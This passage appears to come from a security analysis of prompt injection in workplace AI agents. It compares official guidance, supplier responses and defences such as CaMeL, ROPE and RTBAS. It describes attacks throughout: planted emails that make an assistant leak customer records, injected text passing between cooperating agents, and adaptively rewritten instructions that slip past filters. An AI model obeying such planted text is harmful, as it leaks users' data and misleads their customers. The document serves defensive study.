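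ETSI makes a "data custodian" responsible for integrity, and defines the role as whoever controls the permissions and integrity of the data that an AI system uses. At the coffee company, this might be the person who decides who can edit the wiki. But the main duty that only custodians have is to make sure that a system's use suits the sensitivity of its training data, which mostly concerns confidentiality. Custodians, developers and operators share a broader duty to check and clean data and inputs.

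The standard's first principle is staff awareness, with training suited to each person's job, evidently on the assumption that knowledge affects security. The standard also requires companies to grant an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, "be they internal or external". A company could follow that rule without any theory about hostile text.

| Guidance | Data it clearly tells companies to distrust | Controls it puts first |
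|---|---|---|
| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners, May 2026 | Emails, web results and tool output from outside | Narrow privileges and low-risk tasks |
| Frontier Model Forum, June 2026 | "External data", including web pages, documents and tool output | Fixed limits outside the model, alongside training and filters |
| OWASP, December 2025, as LatticeFlow restates it | All natural-language input, including retrieved content | Treating every such input as untrusted |
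| ETSI, April and December 2025 | Public training data, and inputs in general | Staff training, then secure design and limited permissions |

### Which failures suppliers call vulnerabilities

Whether a supplier calls a failure a vulnerability or expected behaviour helps decide who is responsible for the trust boundary. Suppliers usually accept that they should fix vulnerabilities, but leave customers to deal with expected behaviour. ETSI requires developers and operators to publish a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities, but doesn't say which failures the policy has to cover.

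Suppliers' responses to past reports give some idea of which problems they consider flaws in their AI products. Slack's reply to PromptArmor treated the planted message as normal behaviour. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, which is listed in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, and Salesforce fixed ForcedLeak. Meta blamed separate code rather than its support assistant.

These companies had different products and legal concerns, so their four responses don't amount to a common definition. But they suggest that a supplier is more willing to accept responsibility for data reaching an outsider than for a model being misled. Salesforce's description of its new control as protection after a successful injection fits this, as does OpenAI's view that nobody is likely to solve prompt injection completely. A supplier that counted every successful injection as a vulnerability might never be able to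 fix them all.

A definition based on leaks would leave out some of the coffee company's problems. The supplier would probably investigate if the assistant emailed the customer table to a stranger. But if the assistant quoted a false bank account number from the wiki, the supplier could call that an inaccurate answer or blame the company's data, with some justification, because the company controls the wiki.

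ETSI's standard requires a developer who can't remove a danger to tell the organisation that runs the system, which must then tell the people who use it. Warning users is better than not warning them, but a user such as a clerk can't change the assistant's permissions. The Frontier Model Forum also places some of the responsibility on users, observing that a failure does more damage when they have granted more permissions.

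Past responses are a poor substitute for a written policy, which would apply to the next report and to every customer. The coffee company could ask its supplier, before signing, whether each of these would count as a vulnerability:

1. A stranger's email makes the assistant send a customer's record to an outside address without anyone's approval.
2. The same thing happens after a clerk approves the draft.
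3. A stranger's text makes the assistant give a clerk a false account number, and no data leaves the company.

A supplier that accepts only the first is leaving the rest to the company's clerks and to whoever looks after the wiki.

### How far a buyer could follow the advice

Products and guidance agree most on limiting access. All four documents recommend it in some form, and 16 of the 21 products had a way to do it. They agree less on removing access later. The joint government guidance tells organisations to withdraw extra rights as soon as a task ends, whereas most products in the inventory mainly let permissions grow. Michael and Roesner found that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, kept a folder permission in old sessions, and they couldn't find a way to revoke it within the app. A company could follow the guidance when it installs such a product and gradually stop following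 it without ever deciding to.

Products and official guidance differ mainly on who decides when to ask for human approval. The joint guidance says that designers or operators should decide, not the agent. Codex more or less meets this, because the user chooses whether a model reviews actions. Claude's behaviour under "Needs approval" did not meet it when Michael and Roesner tested it. The coffee company's manager could read the guidance, choose the right setting and still not get the safeguard it describes.

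Buyers could do least about trust labelling. The joint guidance recommends that agents consider how trustworthy a source is, but no product in the inventory gave buyers a way to enforce this. The company could build a rough substitute with two assistants. One would read the mailbox but have no access to the customer database or outgoing mail. The other would have that access but receive only a few fixed details from the first, such as a customer number and a type of fault. The guidance recommends separating agents by function, with strict limits on what passes between them. This could be a lot of work for a company that leases coffee machines, and a customer with an unusual complaint might wait longer for an answer.

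Suppose the company does what it can by restricting recipients, requiring approval for changes to records and switching on a filter. A stranger can no longer steal the customer table by sending an email. But the false account number in the wiki could still reach a customer, because the page is internal, the recipient is on the approved list and the text contains no instruction for a filter to find. One recommendation in the joint guidance would help, which is to confirm critical details in an agent's output against several sources. Mail software that compared every account number with the one in the finance system would stop the false one even if everybody at the company trusted the wiki.

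## Whether beliefs or other causes explain the safeguards chosen

In April 2026, none of the 21 agent products that Wang and colleagues examined let users label data by how much they trusted its source. Wang and colleagues argue that labelling takes effort and also requires users to reason about where data came from in a way that doesn't fit their mental models, which they call a "conceptual mismatch". If they are right, users' mental models are part of the reason that a working safeguard is missing from every product in the sample.

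### The belief explanation

One could argue more strongly than Wang and colleagues do that beliefs explain which safeguards companies choose. Many managers sort data by who may read it, so they would consider the coffee company's wiki internal and think a label calling it both confidential and untrusted was a mistake. They don't ask suppliers for such labels, so suppliers don't build them. Most products do have folder permissions and approval prompts, which resemble things people have used for years. Effort alone doesn't explain the pattern, since researchers have designed forms of labelling that require little work from users, as Wang and colleagues point out.

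There is little evidence that beliefs explain which safeguards are chosen. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no user studies, so they infer what users think from what products lack. They also call the adoption figures a "natural experiment" that supports keeping people involved. In a natural experiment, an outside event affects some people but not others who are similar, as when a law applies on only one side of a border. The adoption figures don't fit that definition, because the suppliers chose their own safeguards and may have copied one another.

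The other missing safeguard, automated checks of an agent's actions against the user's request, is a bigger problem for the belief explanation. These checks require nothing from users, so they can't conflict with anyone's mental model, yet no product in the sample had them. Wang and colleagues suggest that people distrust a safeguard they can't see, especially when it blocks something without saying why. That may be true, but it is a separate explanation from the one for the first safeguard. A single cause could explain both absences if both safeguards stop agents from doing useful work.

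### Designs that keep the mail away from the planner

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set out the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They describe six ways to build agents that follow this principle, some more strictly than others. The table applies them to the coffee company.

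| Pattern | At the coffee company | What it gives up or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The assistant picks from a fixed list, such as "send the repair form", and never sees the result | It can't help with anything that isn't on the list |
| Plan, then execute | It fixes its steps before opening the mail | A stranger's text can still change what a reply says |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each message and answers only yes or no to "Is this a complaint?" | The assistant loses every other detail |
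| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads the mail | The planner can't react to what a message says |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a short program that calls the tools and the reading model | A stranger can still alter text inside a reply |
| Context minimisation | The software turns a customer's question into a database query, then deletes the question | The answer can't take up anything else the customer mentioned |

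CaMeL, the design that tracks where each piece of data came from, belongs to the fifth row. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that its planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. If a clerk asks the assistant to offer a repair date to the customer with the leaking grinder, the planner might write this:

```
message  = find_message("leaking grinder")
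customer = reader("What is the customer number?", message)
slot     = next_repair_slot(customer)
send_mail(address_on_record(customer), slot)
```

Ordinary software runs the program. The reading model could be tricked into returning the wrong customer number, but it has no tools and can't add a line to the program. The software also records that the number came from the mailbox and can block such values from sensitive uses.

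CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents, each running CaMeL, to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the applicant database passed through two of them without effect. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the third. That agent had no record of where the text came from, so it treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the data to an outsider. In a larger set of tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with it, and never when the researchers made the agents pass outside data through a separate channel.

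### How much usefulness the designs lose

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that there is a trade-off but don't measure it. The measurements come from other research, mostly on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks there with a modest loss of usefulness. But Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, and included helpful outside instructions, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first.

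In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried CaMeL with four models on tasks for which nobody can write the program before reading the data. CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the models. "Clear the overnight mail" is such a task, because the steps depend on what is in the messages. A supplier that fully understood prompt injection could therefore still have rejected CaMeL after testing it on customers' real mail.

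Other tests also found a loss, though a smaller one. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL let 2.5% of attacks through and completed 27.5% of tasks, while a filter that uses a language model to remove planted instructions let 7.5% through and completed 90%. These percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL may have let through only one attack and the filter three. The difference in tasks completed is much too large to dismiss as an effect of the small sample.

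Computing costs are less of an obstacle. *CapLite* (2026) reports that CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an agent with no defence. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, the extra tokens would cost about 20 cents a task, which is probably less than the coffee company pays a clerk to read one message. CapLite itself used only 17,100 tokens, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL and blocked every attack. Some defences also slow agents down. An earlier research review by Wang and colleagues found no defence that was trustworthy, useful and fast at the same time.

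The loss of usefulness is a good explanation for CaMeL's absence but less convincing as a general rule, because suppliers do sell safeguards that hinder users. Runtime approval constantly interrupts people, yet most of the products include it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two filters cut the share of ordinary tasks completed by between a quarter and a half, yet filters are also common, though perhaps in less strict versions. Suppliers may accept a safeguard that slows users down more readily than one that makes the product fail at its tasks.

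A simple form of labelling wouldn't limit the assistant much either. If it blocked messages to new addresses once the assistant had read outside mail, the assistant could still answer existing customers. The results for CaMeL don't explain why no product in the sample offered even this simple form.

### RTBAS and the 2% loss

Wang and colleagues report that RTBAS, a research system, prevented all targeted attacks in controlled experiments with only a 2% loss of usefulness, but that no product had adopted it. This seems to contradict the cost explanation, because if a safeguard with so small a drawback was available and nobody used it, something other than cost must have prevented its adoption.

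*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that labels each piece of text for trust and secrecy. Before each step, a screening program selects the earlier text relevant to that step and hides less trusted or more secret material. If the remaining text is too untrusted for the action, the system asks the user.

The 2% figure applies only when an attack is under way. Two versions of the system then lost less than 1% and about 3%. Without an attack they lost 10% and 7.4%, and most office work happens without an attack. If one task in a hundred contained one, the overall loss for the first version would be

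0.99 × 10% + 0.01 × 1% ≈ 9.9%

Results also varied widely between kinds of work, which the average does not show. In tasks on the messaging service Slack, which often involved acting on text from websites, the two versions completed only 22% and 33%. Zhong and colleagues consider such tasks inherently unsafe and think a person should confirm them. That is sensible, but a company that bought an agent for this work would notice how few tasks it completed.

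In the experiment, the software skipped every action that would have needed a user's approval. Real users might have let some legitimate tasks go ahead, but they might also have approved some attacks, as Anthropic's testers did with most of the dangerous commands they saw. The software therefore got its perfect score by refusing every action that needed approval, in tests where the attacker didn't adapt the attacks to the defence.

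RTBAS also depends on trust labels, which the researchers assigned themselves. Wang and colleagues classify it as runtime approval, but its absence partly reflects the same absence of labelling and so adds little independent support for any explanation.

### What a company could buy

A good research design is of little use to a buyer if nobody sells it. ROPE, a defence by Ma, Xiao and colleagues, shows how much work it takes to turn a design into a product. For each sensitive detail of an action, such as the recipient of a payment, ROPE checks whether the value came from the user, a source the user named or a protected record. It reduces task completion less than CaMeL does because the agent can change its plan freely. With one model, an agent using ROPE completed 36.7% of the AgentDyn tasks, compared with 46.7% for an undefended agent, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded.

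To use ROPE, a company needs mail and database software that reports the origin of every value in a form outsiders can't forge, records that strangers can't write to, and a complete list of the tools that change anything. The free-text field in the coffee company's database fails the second requirement because customers can type into it. ROPE can also block legitimate tasks. In one test, the user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill and pay it. ROPE blocked the payment because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill, which an attacker could have written.

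Ma and colleagues published ROPE in August 2026, months after the inventory. RTBAS had been public for about 14 months at the time of the inventory, a short time given how slowly companies adopted zero trust. If lost usefulness was the obstacle, labels should begin to appear in products as designs like ROPE reduce that loss. But if the obstacle was users' mental models, such designs won't help much unless suppliers hide the labels, as Salesforce reportedly does.

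Defaults, rather than beliefs, could determine which safeguards customers have if they never open the settings page. Replit's customers got separate databases when Replit made the separation automatic, whatever they believed about agents. No setting would have helped with EchoLeak. But some users override defaults, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks switched off. Defaults probably have the most effect on safeguards that don't interrupt anyone.

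Compliance and liability may matter to larger buyers. One software team in the earlier research tested for security only before an external audit, and most companies pursuing zero trust cited best practice as the main reason. An auditor can easily check a list of permissions or a log of approvals. Approval also lets a supplier argue after an accident that the customer was responsible, because the customer's own clerk clicked "allow". Official guidance covers narrow privileges much more than labels, so a company that followed it would have roughly the safeguards in the inventory. This match doesn't show that buyers were following the guidance, and the joint government document came out in May 2026, too late to have influenced products examined in April.

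### When the product teaches the belief

Products can also shape what people believe. A coding agent that asks before it writes files but never before it reads them may lead users to think that reading is safe. A survey that compared beliefs with safeguards would find a link, and a researcher could easily mistake the beliefs for the cause of the safeguards.

Suppose 20% of managers know that strangers can write to a mailbox their assistant reads, and this has no effect on what they buy. One product marks every outside message with a label, and 60% of its buyers who didn't know learn from it. A year later, the share of its buyers who know is

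0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 68%

Among buyers of a product without labels, the share who understand the danger is still 20%. The survey would show that companies with the safeguard understand the danger far better, even though understanding did not influence the purchase.

### Relying on a filter

The belief that a filter can tell instructions from data deserves its own test, because a small failure rate sounds reassuring. Suppose a filter stops 99% of hostile messages and each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is

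1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

The attacker has an even chance after 69 attempts, which is an afternoon's work if the target is a public service address.

Real attack attempts aren't independent. The same email sent 200 times may fail every time, which helps the defender, but an attacker can also learn from failures. In AutoDojo, a language model rewrote the planted instructions over six rounds, given only whether earlier versions had worked. Against one filter that had blocked every standard attack, the rewritten ones succeeded 28% of the time. The attacks did best when the user had let the outside text determine what to do, as in "do everything on my to-do list", because the planted text then didn't have to look like an instruction.

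*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) found a similar weakness using 8,400 professional-looking emails. The emails came in versions that differed only in whether one clause claimed authority. Two of Meta's filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

Narisetty and colleagues conclude that prompt injection in an agent with tools is an authorisation problem. They note that attackers who adapted to twelve published defences got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences had reported almost no successful attacks. When they wrote in June 2026, defences that limit actions had not been tested this way. Ma and colleagues have since included four of these defences in AutoDojo. CaMeL and ROPE held up well because they check where a value came from and don't depend on how a message is worded.

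### Models trained to resist

Models are getting harder to fool with planted instructions. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on planted instructions that another model had improved through up to 240 attempts each. They taught it to answer as the original model would have if the instruction weren't there. They then attacked it on 80 AgentDojo cases, with up to 800 attempts per case. The attack succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 78.8% for an earlier trained defence and 81.3% for the undefended model.

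If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 800 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed, so this model did far better than the imaginary filter. It also remained as useful, completing 71.7% of the AgentDyn tasks both before and after training. CaMeL's result on those tasks is a reason to choose a trained model over strict separation, at least for open-ended work.

Chen and colleagues don't think prompt injection is solved. The attacks that still worked tended to present an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the job, for example through a note in a project file that the tests would pass only after the agent had created and run some extra code. A successful attack cost about $35 on average, which is little compared with the value of a customer database. The training also depends on somebody telling the model which text is untrusted. If the coffee company's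 software presents the wiki as trusted, the model has no reason to resist an instruction there.

Better models therefore reduce the value of some other safeguards and may increase the value of others. Filters lose some value because they add protection only against messages that would have fooled the model. Approval prompts may lose more, because a clerk who sees one bad request a year is unlikely to be looking for it. Automated checks against the user's request will have trouble with attacks that look like part of the job. Narrow permissions keep most of their value because they also limit the damage from stolen credentials and ordinary mistakes. Labels could become more useful because trained models need them and because, as Peters-Gill and colleagues found, the penalty for using their version of CaMeL tends to shrink as models improve.

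This makes mistaken beliefs harder to measure. A manager who said in 2024 that the model would ignore a stranger's orders was badly wrong, but one who says so about a well-trained model in late 2026 is right most of the time and may have skipped a safeguard for a fairly good reason. Researchers would need to compare each answer with the product the manager uses.

### Studies that could separate the causes

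Because using a product can change managers' beliefs, researchers could question them before the purchase, when their company starts looking for an assistant, then check the settings six months after installation. A link between the beliefs and the settings still wouldn't prove that one influenced the other, since a company with a large security team may have both better-informed managers and more money for safeguards.

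Following the same companies over time rules out causes that stay constant, such as size or industry. The best time to do this would be when a supplier adds trust labels to a product that thousands of companies already use, because every customer would then have the same option at no extra charge. If companies whose staff already knew who could write to their data turned the labels on much more often than the others, that would support the belief explanation. If hardly any companies turned them on, whether or not their staff knew this, a better guess would be that the labels block too much work, and researchers could ask companies that tried the labels why they gave up.

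Random assignment gives the clearest answer. Researchers would train staff at half the companies on how outside text reaches an agent, and give the others an equally long course on an unrelated security subject. They would assign whole companies, because colleagues talk. Suppose that after six months 70% of managers in the first group know that strangers can write to the mailbox, compared with 30% in the second, and that 35% and 25% have restricted outgoing mail. The effect of the belief on managers who acquired it through the training is

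(35% − 25%) ÷ (70% − 30%) = 25 percentage points

An 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size in the restriction would require about 330 companies in each group. The calculation also assumes that the course changed choices only by changing this belief. If it mainly persuaded managers that head office cared about security, the 25 points would measure obedience to head office rather than the effect of the belief. The other course helps to guard against this, as would asking managers what they think head office wants.
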